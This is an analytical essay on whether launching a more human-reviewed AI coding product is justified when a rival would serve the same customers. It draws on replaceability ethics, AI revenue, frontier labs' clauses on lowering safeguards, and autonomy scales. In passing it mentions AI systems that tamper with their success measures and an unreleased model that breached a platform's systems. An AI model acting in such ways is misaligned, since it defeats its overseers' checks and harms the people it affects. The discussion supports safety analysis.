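# Comparing product designs as well as revenue when a rival would otherwise build the AI product

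## The argument and its premises

People who worry about the pace of AI development often judge a new AI product by the revenue it brings into the industry. A company that accepts this test may still defend a launch by arguing that a competitor would otherwise have won the same customers, so the launch adds no revenue and does not speed up the development of the most capable models. This defence leaves out differences between the products. If the competitor's product would act more on its own, with less checking by people, the launch can change how people use AI even if total revenue stays the same. The case for counting that change draws on moral philosophy and the economics of competing products, and it can fail at several separate points.

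Suppose a company is deciding whether to launch a coding assistant for software teams. When a programmer asks it to move a firm's customer records to a new database, the assistant reads the existing code, writes a plan listing the files it will change and the commands it will run, and waits for a person to approve the plan. Another company sells the same teams an agent that, given the same request, changes the files and runs the commands without asking anyone, then reports when the records have moved. Both companies rent a language model from a model company (a firm that trains its own models, such as Anthropic or OpenAI), and they charge about the same price.

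The entrant is the company deciding whether to launch, and the rival is the company that would otherwise serve the customers. The counterfactual is what would have happened without the launch. In the example, software teams would have worked with the rival's agent. Diverted demand is the part of the entrant's sales that would otherwise have gone to the rival. Replaceability is a broader term for the degree to which someone else would have produced the same result anyway. An entrant's revenue can be wholly replaceable even if its product design is not.

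The design gap is the difference between the entrant's product and the one the rival would have sold to the same customers. In the example, the products differ in autonomy, or how much a product does without a person directing or approving it, and in review. A step that asks a person to approve a plan counts as nominal review, whether or not the person reads the plan. Review is effective only if it catches a measurable share of the errors or harmful actions that reach it. The entrant's assistant has nominal review, but whether that review is effective depends on the programmers.

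### How a subscription reaches a training run

Frontier acceleration is faster development of the most capable AI models. The usual complaint against application companies is that they help fund it. A software team pays the entrant a subscription, and the entrant pays a model company for the requests its assistant sends to the model. The model company then spends some of that income, along with the capital investors provide because of it, on the chips and staff that train the next model.

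Dickens (2025), in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?*, tried to quantify the last step for a person who subscribes to a chatbot directly. The middle estimate was that an extra dollar of revenue adds $7 to a model company's valuation, a typical multiple for startups that year, although Anthropic had just raised money at 36 times revenue. Companies can then raise capital worth 5% to 20% of their valuation, so a dollar of subscription brings in between 35 cents and $1.40 of new capital. Dickens divided the extra spending by the $66 billion that frontier companies might spend in 2026, then multiplied the result by a guess at what it would cost to cancel their harm through donations to AI safety work. The mean answer was 87 cents of donations for each dollar of subscription, and the median was 6 cents, because most of the harm comes from a small chance that the true figure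 is very large. Dickens admitted to having no clue about the total cost of cancelling the harm, so neither number deserves much weight, but founders are troubled by the same chain from revenue to harm.

Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October 2026, provides evidence on how strong the links are. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that many of the company's customers pay by usage, so extra requests from an application become revenue almost at once. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. That share is roughly $8 billion, based on the revenue figures in *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the filing. One very large buyer can therefore matter to a model company's budget, but a new coding assistant with a few hundred customers cannot, at least on its own.

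Anthropic has also come to depend more on customers to pay for its computing. Parekh calculated that it spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026, so revenue went from about 40% of the bill to about twice the bill. Anthropic has since committed to far larger sums, $637 billion by Fried's account and about $800 billion by Parekh's, with minimum payments due no matter how little of the capacity it uses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, noted that these commitments could put heavy pressure on margins if customer demand slows.

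There is good reason to doubt that another dollar of revenue buys another dollar of training. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from customers in the first half of 2026 and $110.8 billion from financing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, pointed out that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it. With that much cash, it is not delaying training runs for lack of a little more revenue. But the cash would cover at most a fifth of its computing commitments, and investors lend to the company and buy its shares because they expect its revenue to grow. An application's sales therefore probably affect training more through investors' expectations over several years than through the cash on hand in any one month. Dickens modelled the effect in much the same way, counting the capital that a dollar of revenue attracts but not the dollar itself.

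Diversion breaks this chain at its first step. Suppose a software team pays the entrant $100 a month and the entrant passes $40 of it to a model company. If the entrant had stayed out, the team would have paid the rival $100, and the rival would have passed $40 to the same model company. The model company receives $40 either way, shows investors the same growth and trains the same models on the same dates. Dickens's model has no term for this because it treats every subscription as new revenue.

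The cancellation is exact only if the rival would win all of the customers, charge them as much, and send as large a share to model companies. The rival's agent, which works unattended for an hour, may well use the model more than the entrant's assistant, which stops for approval. The entrant's launch would then slightly reduce the model company's income. But some software teams may refuse to let an unsupervised agent work on their code. If those teams would otherwise have bought nothing, the entrant's sales to them are new revenue and the ordinary complaint applies.

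An application can also affect the frontier in ways other than through money. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, distinguished applications at the edge of AI progress, such as tools for automated negotiation, from applications that help to automate research. They expected applications at the edge to have very little net effect on when transformative AI arrives, because hype and investment would bring the date forward while the loss of talented people from other AI work would push it back. A coding assistant is hard to classify, since the people who build frontier models also write code. If the entrant sold mainly to model companies, its contribution to their research could matter more than its subscription fees.

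### The six premises

No single published work seems to state the whole argument, so the following version is a reconstruction. It concludes that the entrant's launch does more good than harm, and it has six premises:

1. The rival would capture the same demand. The software teams that buy the entrant's assistant would otherwise have bought the rival's agent.
2. The rival's product would be more autonomous and less reviewed.
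3. That difference makes the entrant's product safer.
4. The difference lasts.
5. The difference spreads beyond the entrant's customers, or at least rivals do not respond in a way that undoes it.
6. The gain outweighs any revenue that the entry does add.

The argument shares premise 1 with the ordinary defence of a launch but differs from it in premise 2. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt described the ordinary form of replaceability when they warned that people who invest in a useful application "might just be displacing equivalent work" that the market would have paid for anyway. According to the design argument, the work is not equivalent. Somebody will sell software teams a product that writes code, but whether a programmer sees the plan before the commands run depends on who sells it. Philosophers writing about replaceability discuss how far a person may take credit for such a difference.

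These two premises are in tension, because the rival's agent is a good substitute for the entrant's assistant to the extent that buyers see little difference between them, while the launch improves safety to the extent that the difference is large. A software team that cares a lot about approving plans will gladly choose the entrant's assistant, but it is also the team least likely to have bought the rival's agent otherwise. The argument works best for buyers who would take either product, perhaps because both come with the same model at the same price, and who then work in whatever way the product makes easiest. The number of such buyers is an empirical question, and an entrant that assumes every customer is one of them has probably overstated its case.

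Premise 3 has to hold for actual users. A programmer who approves forty plans a day may stop reading them by the second week, and the assistant then differs from an agent only in requiring a click. The rival's product might run automatic tests that catch more faulty commands than the programmer does. The designs would still differ, but the assistant would be no safer than the rival's product, and might be less safe.

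Premise 4 can fail if either company changes its product. The rival may add an approval step because large customers ask for one, in which case the entrant has only made that change happen sooner. The entrant may also remove its own approval step when customers complain that it slows them down. A launch decision depends on what the company will sell over several years, and the version in the launch announcement is weak evidence of what that will be.

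Premise 5 extends the argument beyond the entrant's customers. A usage norm is the amount of autonomy and review that users, buyers and makers of AI products treat as normal. A spillover is a change in products or habits among people who are not the entrant's customers. If programmers who learned to read plans at one firm expect to read them at the next, and that firm's buyers begin to ask for the feature, that is a spillover and perhaps the beginning of a norm. But a rival that has lost its cautious customers might instead court the remaining ones with an agent that requires even less review.

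The premises support two different benefits, and an entrant can produce one without the other. The benefit to the entrant's own customers depends on what they would have used instead (premise 1), how little review that would have involved (premise 2), and whether the extra review prevents harm (premise 3). How long the products stay different affects only the size of this benefit. If the two products become alike after eighteen months, the software teams have still had eighteen months of safer work. The benefit also does not depend on spread to other people, although a rival that reacts badly could harm its own customers enough to outweigh the gain.

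A shift in usage norms requires more. The difference has to last long enough for habits, purchasing rules and competitors' default settings to form around it, so there is no effect unless premise 4 holds. The first half of premise 5 also has to be completely true. Diverted demand matters less here. An assistant sold only to teams with no other AI product could still lead the rest of the market to expect a plan before an action, but all of its revenue would be new and would count against it under premise 6.

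Neither benefit can justify the launch without premise 6, because premise 1 is unlikely to be wholly true. For applications that do speed up AI, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would similarly weigh the expected benefit of having the application earlier against the better state the world might be in if transformative AI came later. They added that, however bad one thinks acceleration is, some applications will probably be worth it. A numerical estimate can put both sides of the comparison on the same scale, at least roughly.

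### The 2025 discussion of "net positive" startups

Founders who care about AI safety have debated these decisions in public, though mostly the revenue side. In 2025 a founder at Coordinal Research, which works on automating safety research, started a discussion on the web forum LessWrong with the post *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*. A dispute about Mechanize, a startup that three former employees of the research group Epoch had set up to automate ordinary labour, prompted the post. The founder described three years of contradictory advice, sometimes from the same person a month apart, and asked whether a startup that brings powerful AI slightly closer can make up for it by working on the core problems of alignment. The founder also asked whether some kinds of product do net harm regardless of other factors. The candidates included companies that build scaffolds, the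 software around a language model that lets it plan and use tools. Both companies in the coding example build scaffolds.

The broadest worry in the thread was that any AI startup is bad because it draws investment into AI and so shortens the time until very powerful systems arrive. One participant had heard this view and wanted more clarity on it. Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, rejected it as a general rule. Habryka thought almost all startups are good for the world, except for a small set that bet on creating very powerful general AI or that speed up AI-driven research. Habryka was less certain about Elicit, an AI tool for searching and summarising scientific papers. Whether its effect was good or bad was "not super obvious", but Habryka did not think it was bringing powerful AI much closer, making the transition more abrupt or using up political goodwill. Habryka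 viewed the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno more favourably, though the investment they attract might still make them harmful on balance.

Another commenter was much harsher, writing, "Safety-conscious people are starting too many companies, not too few." As far as this commenter could tell, every for-profit company that such people had founded had done net harm. The commenter later called the statement too general and limited it to generalist frontier companies, adding that narrow AI companies with useful services and almost no chance of accelerating general AI are probably net positive. Under this much narrower claim, the entrant in the coding example would count as probably net positive instead of harmful. So would its rival, since the test is whether a company accelerates general AI, and both companies rent their model from somebody else.

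A third contribution sorted companies into positive, negative and debatable. Firms that work on interpretability, alignment, evaluation or security were positive, and firms that shorten timelines or worsen a race without a compensating benefit were negative. Cursor and Replit, which both sell AI coding tools, were debatable because they apply AI to a specific problem without generally increasing its capabilities. The sorting did not consider how much their products do before a person looks at the result. The category may not be stable even by its own criteria, since by October 2026 Parekh was describing Elon Musk's competitor to Anthropic's coding products as "Cursor-driven Grok".

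When the participants discussed something other than acceleration, it was mostly companies whose product is itself safety work, such as testing models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), or financial structures that might keep a founder honest. One suggestion was that a startup could sell an option to buy it for a billion dollars, so that it would gain nothing from growing beyond that value. The participants wrote almost nothing about what an ordinary application's customers would otherwise have bought, or how they would have worked with that other product. By the thread's main test, a new company that takes all its demand from rivals has no effect, whether or not its assistant has an approval step.

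The closest this literature comes to a design argument is a short appendix by Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt on helping safer approaches to AI succeed over less safe ones. Their example was favouring agents built by scaffolding a language model over agents trained end to end, because people can more easily see what a scaffolded agent is doing. They also thought it worth shaping how developers structure key applications, and that early choices could last because later work builds on the foundations already available. They gave reasons for scepticism too. Some approaches may win whatever anyone does, competing with well-funded developers may cost too much, and promoting an approach to AI may speed up the whole field more than promoting a single application would. The first two doubts apply directly to the coding example. If unsupervised agents are going to win because they finish more work per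 dollar, or if the rival can afford to undercut the entrant until it gives up, the approval step will lose its customers and disappear.

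## When someone else would do the job differently

A person choosing between jobs faces the entrant's decision on a smaller scale, and philosophers have mostly discussed replaceability in that form. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, described a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a doctor for a charity in the developing world. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned this one down, the charity would hire a slightly less efficient doctor who would save nine. Sophie therefore saves one extra life a week by taking the job.

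MacAskill wanted to show that Sophie could do more good by taking a well-paid job and donating two-thirds of her salary, since whoever took that job in her place would probably donate very little. Sophie would make little difference in the charity job only because her replacement is nearly as good, so the argument doesn't show that replaceable workers make no difference. If Sophie would save ten lives a week and the other doctor four, she would add six by accepting, even though the charity would fill the post without her. If the other doctor would save twelve, two fewer lives would be saved each week if Sophie accepted. In a rough estimate for a typical graduate, MacAskill assumed that only half of the good done in a charity job would happen anyway.

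The effect of taking a job depends on both whether someone else would otherwise do it and how they would do it. The usual defence of an AI launch is based only on whether someone else would do it.

### Two posts that someone will fill either way

The comparison is harder to accept when the work is harmful whoever does it. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall), published an example about George, a chemist who is deeply opposed to chemical weapons. A laboratory offers him a job developing them. If he refuses, his family will be poor, and another chemist will take the job and pursue the research with far more zeal. By the comparison used for Sophie, George should accept, because the laboratory will have a chemist either way and the weapons research will advance less with a reluctant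 one.

MacAskill offered the real case of Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis that made mess kits and later ammunition. Schindler used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews, and he deliberately ran the factories less efficiently than someone else in his place would have. People admire him for it, and MacAskill thought they would still want him to have stayed even if he could instead have escaped and saved far fewer people.

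In both cases, the man who takes the post is like the entrant, and the person who would otherwise take it is like the rival. The laboratory's research programme and the army's orders correspond to the software teams' demand for a coding product, which somebody will meet. George's reluctance and Schindler's slow production match the difference between the two product designs. Schindler is the closer match because he ran a business and did some of his good through how he ran it.

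But a laboratory has one post to fill, and George does not create a second by accepting it. A company can enlarge its market. Suppose that of every 100 teams that buy the entrant's assistant, 80 would otherwise have used the rival's agent and 20 would have gone on writing code by hand. Suppose also that a team has five serious accidents a year with the agent and three with the assistant, on top of any that it would have had by hand. The launch then prevents 160 accidents among the first group and causes 60 among the second, a net reduction of 100. If only half of the teams would have used the agent, the launch prevents 100 accidents and causes 150. In general, it reduces accidents only if the diverted share of the entrant's customers is larger than the entrant's accident rate divided by the rival's, which is 60% here. For George the diverted share is always 100%, so being even slightly less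 harmful than the other chemist is enough. (The sum leaves out whatever good the assistant does for the 20 new teams.)

George keeps the zealous chemist out of that laboratory by accepting the job, although the chemist may find another. The entrant's launch, by contrast, leaves the rival with its agent, its engineers and most of its customers, and the rival can change its product in response.

Schindler's case differs from the entrant's in two ways that weaken it as a precedent. His customer did not choose the inefficiency and would presumably have removed an owner who admitted to it, whereas the entrant has to sell its approval step openly to teams that can leave. Schindler also did good with the profits, so admiration for him is poor evidence that slower production alone would have justified running the factories. The entrant's revenue counts against it, because part of that money goes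 to companies that train frontier models.

### Integrity and harm

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams used George's story to object to how utilitarians reach their answers, not to show that the answers are wrong. In a companion case, Jim can shoot one villager to prevent the murder of twenty, and Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot. But a utilitarian treats George's work and the other chemist's work as two possible sources of the same output, so George must set aside a conviction he has built his life around whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce a better outcome. Someone who always decided this way would have no convictions of his own to act from. This loss of wholeness is what Williams meant by an attack on integrity. Counting George's distress in the calculation does not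 solve the problem, because a person who treats a deep conviction as one more factor to weigh has already given it up.

MacAskill granted the point for George but doubted that it applies to many real careers, because some people have no deep commitment against the work and others have one that rests on a mistake. A campaigner who hates petrochemical companies because they damage the climate may do more for the climate by working for one and donating the salary. MacAskill's historical example was Friedrich Engels, who took a job he hated at his family's capitalist firm to support Karl Marx's research. This reply is persuasive if the deeper commitment is to a result, but not if it is to take no part in a certain kind of work, which is roughly George's position.

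Founders can have either kind of commitment. A founder who wants people to stay in charge of what software does for them can build the coding assistant without George's conflict, because the approval step puts that conviction into practice. Another founder may have resolved never to send money to companies that train frontier models. Every subscription breaks that resolution, even if the rival would have sent the same company the same amount, so this founder still has a moral reason not to launch.

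A separate objection is that many moral theories forbid harming someone even if another person would have done it anyway. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, a post from 80,000 Hours, the career-advice organisation of which MacAskill was president, gave the example that it is still wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to shoot them.

The Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a post on an Oxford practical ethics blog, took the objection further. If an equally qualified person would otherwise do the job, and whoever takes it instead means to do less harm, the argument seems to permit anything from dealing drugs to dropping a nuclear bomb. MacAskill had excluded "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing, but the blogger thought his reasons were too weak to distinguish them from banking. In the comments, the philosopher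 Richard Yetter Chappell proposed a clearer boundary. Replaceability cannot excuse jobs that consist of acts wrong in themselves, such as gross violations of rights, but when a job contributes to harm indirectly, it is reasonable to ask what would have happened otherwise. The blogger replied that if ten hitmen kill someone by each giving a dose of poison too small to kill on its own, all ten have done something terrible.

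Selling a coding assistant falls on the permitted side of Chappell's boundary, because it violates nobody's rights and the harm comes from accidents that neither the entrant nor its customers want. Speeding up frontier AI is more like the hitmen's ten doses, since many companies each add a little money to something that some of their founders think could end in catastrophe. The parallel is loose, because the hitmen intend the death and act together. Still, it gives those founders a reason not to assume their payments to a model company are harmless just because a rival would have made them.

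MacAskill's main reply to the harm objection was that sometimes nobody is worse off. Carbon dioxide harms everyone slightly, wherever it comes from. If Sophie works as a petrochemical engineer and her company emits no more than it would have if someone else had taken the job, she has made no one worse off, and the people her donations reach are better off. If she reduces the emissions, everyone gains. MacAskill compared this to Jim's choice, since the villager Jim shoots would have died anyway.

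That reply works only if the same people are at risk either way, and usually they are not. MacAskill discussed a trader whose speculation on wheat makes prices less stable for the global poor. Another trader would have done similar damage, but through different trades and so to different people. The entrant is in the same situation. A tired programmer may approve a faulty plan, and the entrant's assistant may then destroy one firm's customer records. Without the launch, the rival's agent might have destroyed another firm's. The first firm's customers are worse off because the entrant launched, even if there are fewer accidents overall. Unlike the software team, they never chose either product.

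For such cases MacAskill relied on the difference between intending harm and merely foreseeing it. If the trader does less damage than the replacement would have, the choice resembles diverting a runaway train from a track with five people on it to a track with one, which most people accept. If the trader does at least as much damage as the replacement would have, the choice is closer to bombing an ammunition factory knowing that civilians will die, and only a much larger benefit could justify it. MacAskill noted that it does not seem right to cause 100 civilian deaths to save 101 other people. An entrant whose product is only marginally safer than the rival's should therefore be cautious. Its estimate of the difference could easily be wrong, and it would be exposing new people to harm for very little gain.

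In 2015, 80,000 Hours retracted part of its earlier advice. It had sometimes suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero after subtracting what a replacement would have done, and had used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In a new post, it argued that replaceability shows only that a person's true impact is less than their direct impact, by an unknown amount. Even if the true impact is half the direct impact, taking a very harmful job still does a lot of harm. The employer may be unable to hire anyone else at the same salary. The person offered the job was the top candidate and may be much better than the next. The person who loses out will work somewhere else, which has further effects that are hard to trace. 80,000 Hours apologised for being slow to correct the record and worried that it had discouraged people from taking valuable jobs, including jobs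 at 80,000 Hours.

These doubts also apply to the entrant, since the rival may not be able to serve every team at the entrant's price. "Less than" can also mislead when the work is harmful. George's direct effect would be to develop weapons, but his true effect would be to slow their development, so the two differ in direction as well as in size. 80,000 Hours allowed for the opposite reversal, in which someone does a valuable job worse than their replacement would have and so has a negative true impact. It advised researching the particular case, for instance by asking an employer what it would do if it could not hire you. The entrant can similarly ask its customers what they would have bought otherwise.

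### When companies compare their safeguards with a competitor's

Companies that train frontier models also reason about what others would do in their place. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously, not only whether they do. The entrant's reasoning is similar, but it concerns an approval step rather than safeguards and careful training. Some of these companies have also treated a competitor's weaker precautions as a reason to relax their own.

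The relevant clauses appear in safety frameworks, in which AI companies set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what protections they will then apply. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how these frameworks treat marginal risk, the risk that a model adds relative to some baseline. Thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline.

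Anthropic's policy on less careful rivals was among the most direct. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI set more conditions, summarised in its April 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It would first confirm rigorously that the competitor had released such a system, announce any change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

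The other four companies wrote less about it. Google DeepMind said it might adjust its security levels if a model was no more capable than public models with weaker security. Meta set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Microsoft and Amazon planned to measure what a model adds to tools already available, which may include other companies' models.

This argument makes some sense, because refusing dangerous help in one model may protect nobody if anyone can already get it from another. Williams and colleagues replied that a company would have to establish three things before relying on the argument, and would struggle with each. First, it would need to know that the competitor's model has the dangerous capability, but companies have trouble determining this even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025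 while still unsure whether the model required them. Second, the company would need to know that the competitor's protections are weaker, although some of them are confidential and others do not show in a model's behaviour. Third, it would have to show that lowering its own protections leaves total risk about the same.

Whether total risk stays the same depends on the type of harm. For deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon, it stays the same only if the terrorist knows about the competitor's weakly protected model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues considered the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. A terrorist might just use the best-known model, so weakening its protections could add to the risk. Accidents are simpler because they increase with the number of people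 exposed. If one chatbot gives dangerous health advice and a second company relaxes its own chatbot to match, the second company's users are exposed too. For loss of control over an AI system, the brief's example was a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. A second model like it would roughly double the chance, and the two might also make each other more dangerous.

Even perfect assessments could leave everyone worse off if the least careful company set the standard for the rest, or if many companies each accepted a small increase in harm until the total was large. Williams and colleagues found it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by arguing that a competitor had killed more passengers. They also described a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's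 operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some countries would hold all five liable. This case has the same structure as the ten doses of poison, except that nobody intends to kill.

Anthropic dropped its clause in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that, under earlier versions of the policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite in February. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July and still listed as current on 2 December, no longer contains the sentence about lowering safeguards.

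But the reasoning behind the clause has become more prominent. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. It explains that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the February rewrite as dropping the commitment not to release potentially unsafe models if somebody else had done so first.

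The new policy does add procedural checks. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on the argument that its own share is relatively low, it must publish how its models and protections compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve. Anthropic has also committed to maintaining or improving its existing protections, which are meant to keep its models from helping with simpler chemical and biological weapons.

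An appendix to the policy uses the comparison to raise standards. If every competitor with a "highly capable" model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, delaying its own work until it can. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone, it will delay until it can make such an argument itself. These commitments may soon matter. "Highly capable" refers to a threshold for automated AI research, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic declared in a filing of 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. But the commitments require strong evidence about competitors, which Anthropic concedes it will often lack. Anthropic can also be more cautious than the policy requires. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new advanced models so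 that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

OpenAI's clause lasted longer. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, as the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after an unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework to the company's newest model and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The clause therefore seems to have been in force then, but whether it survives depends on the rewrite. The wording from Meta, Microsoft and Amazon dates from February 2025 and Google DeepMind's from September 2025,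 and any of it may have changed since.

The entrant's argument differs from these clauses in what it compares. The entrant compares its product with the rival's agent, which its customers would have used if it had stayed out. A company that lowers its safeguards already has users, most of whom would otherwise have kept using its product with the stronger protections. For those users, the right comparison is with the company's earlier product, and they can only lose protection from the change. The entrant would be doing the same thing to its own customers if it launched its assistant with an approval step and later removed the step because the rival's agent has none.

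The difference is less clear when strict safeguards drive customers away. Suppose again that teams have three accidents a year with the assistant and five with the rival's agent, and that a looser version of the assistant would mean 3.5. If half of the entrant's 100 teams would otherwise leave for the agent, loosening reduces the total from 400 accidents to 350. If only ten would leave, loosening raises the total from 320 to 350. The change helps only if more than 25 teams would leave. Loosening would meet OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay above the competitor's in both cases, since 3.5 accidents is still fewer than five. An entrant could therefore keep loosening its product until it was only slightly safer than the rival's. To avoid that, it has to compare each change with its own previous version and estimate how many customers would otherwise have left, which a company under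 commercial pressure is likely to overestimate.

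## What a more human-reviewed design is, and whether it is safer

The accident rates in the previous section for the two coding products were only illustrations. Premise 3 is that the real rates would also favour the entrant. To test this, a company has to know where the two products differ and whether the differences prevent any harm.

### The parts of a design

Two products can differ in what they do without being asked, which actions need a person's approval, their default settings, whether users can undo what the product did, and how much of its reasoning a person can inspect. A product may be more cautious than its competitor in one of these respects and less cautious in another.

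What a product does without being asked depends on its tools as well as its rules. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes autonomy from agency, which grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that runs all day unsupervised but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency. The entrant could therefore prevent some accidents without human review by never giving its assistant the password to the live database.

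A person can approve an agent's individual actions, its plan or its finished result. A request to run one command shows exactly what will happen next but little about why. A plan shows the purpose, but the commands the agent then runs may differ from it. Finished code shows what the agent did, and reviewing it works well as long as the agent did nothing irreversible before the review.

Many users never change default settings, so few programmers will use an approval step if they have to find it in a settings menu. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can either ask the user before it runs a command or leave the decision to an automated check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and team plans would start with the automated check.

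The ability to undo an action can matter more than approval. Suppose the rival's agent copies the database before changing it and the entrant's assistant does not. A programmer who approves the assistant's bad plan may then lose the customer records for good, while the rival's customers could restore theirs in an hour. The entrant's product would be more dangerous despite getting more human review. Inspectable reasoning, such as a log of each step and the reason for it, helps only if somebody reads it.

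Feng and colleagues' scale has five levels, each named after the user's role. The table applies it to the request to move a firm's customer records.

| Level | User's role | How the records would move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The programmer does the work and asks the agent for help with single steps |
| 2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, the programmer edits it, and they divide the steps between them |
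| 3 | Consultant | The agent drafts a plan, revises it when the programmer asks for changes, then carries it out and checks back for advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent displays its plan but goes ahead, stopping only when it is stuck, needs a password or reaches an action that requires sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the programmer can only read the log or press an emergency stop |

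The entrant's assistant is at level 3. The rival's agent is at level 5, or level 4 if it stops when it gets stuck. Both companies rent the same kind of model, which fits Feng and colleagues' main claim that autonomy is a design decision and need not rise with capability. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for classifying companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' scale and requires stricter controls at higher levels.

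But a lower level is not always safer. The scale leaves out default settings and whether actions can be undone, and it records whether an agent asks the user, not whether the user's answer is any good. For example, Feng and colleagues consider an agent that can earn money on its own about as risky as one that needs a single click of approval first, although the two are at different levels. They also list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem of level 4.

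### Supervising the process or the outcome

Ought, a non-profit machine learning lab, made a broader case for keeping people involved in how a system reaches its answers in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which describes a spectrum. At one end, developers break a task into steps that people can understand, then supervise the reasoning in each step. At the other end, they train the whole system at once and adjust it based on the quality of the final results.

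Ought used the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trusting a process. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding them, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. An AI system's literature review on iron supplements can work the same way. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each one studied similar people and was a randomised trial, discards those that fail either check, and summarises the rest. A person can check any of these steps without already knowing the right answer.

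Ought gave two main reasons for preferring this approach. Some tasks, such as policy decisions and forecasts over decades, do not produce results in time to train on. And a capable system trained on a measure of success may learn to raise the measure in ways nobody wanted, including by tampering with it. Ought conceded that most systems would end up somewhere in between, and that training a system as a whole almost always does better on any single measure. It also acknowledged that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained this way had outperformed those built from understandable steps.

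This distinction is about how developers build and train a system, while the entrant's approval step is about how customers use one, so a product can have one kind of oversight without the other. The assistant shows its plan to a programmer, but the model behind it may have learned to code largely by being rewarded for passing tests, and the entrant had no say in that. A system whose steps were carefully supervised during development could also run all night with nobody watching. The entrant can claim the advantages Ought describes only for the scaffold it builds around the rented model.

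Ought built Elicit, the research assistant that Habryka was unsure about, on this idea. Elicit had about 1,500 monthly users when Ought set out its plans for 2022. A commenter asked whether it might speed up AI capabilities research more than safety research. Even if Elicit added something to capabilities, Ought expected it to reduce risk overall by improving people's thinking about risk and moving machine learning towards methods that are easier to align. This is roughly the comparison in premise 6, although Ought put no numbers on it and did not ask what researchers would otherwise have used. In 2023, Elicit said it also hoped users would learn that they can demand transparency and control from language model products generally.

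Elicit now describes its design differently for different products. Its tool for systematic reviews, the formal surveys of evidence that medicine relies on, is still close to Ought's original idea. In May 2026, Elicit called the tool auditable at every step and said the company has long believed in process supervision. The software gives a reason and a supporting quotation for every paper it excludes, and it links each number it extracts to the source passage. It can act as the second reviewer alongside a person or support two human reviewers. Elicit reported that the software alone finds 97% of the relevant abstracts, compared with 98% for two people, and lets through far fewer irrelevant ones.

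Elicit's newer Research Agent gives the user less to approve than its earlier automated reports did. In early 2025, Elicit advertised that users of those reports could "understand and edit every intermediate step". In August 2026, it described the agent in terms of "process verification" and "transparency by default", meaning that users can follow the agent's reasoning as it works and check each sentence against a citation. According to Elicit's help page, the agent may ask some clarifying questions, then makes a plan and carries it out. The user can watch, or leave and review the output at the end. Routines, a feature from September, has the agent repeat research on a schedule and report back for review.

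The Research Agent is at about level 4 on the five-level scale. A product that copied its design would differ from an opaque competitor's mainly in how easily people can inspect its work, and much less in how often it waits for them. Whether that makes anyone safer depends on how well people find errors when they look.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

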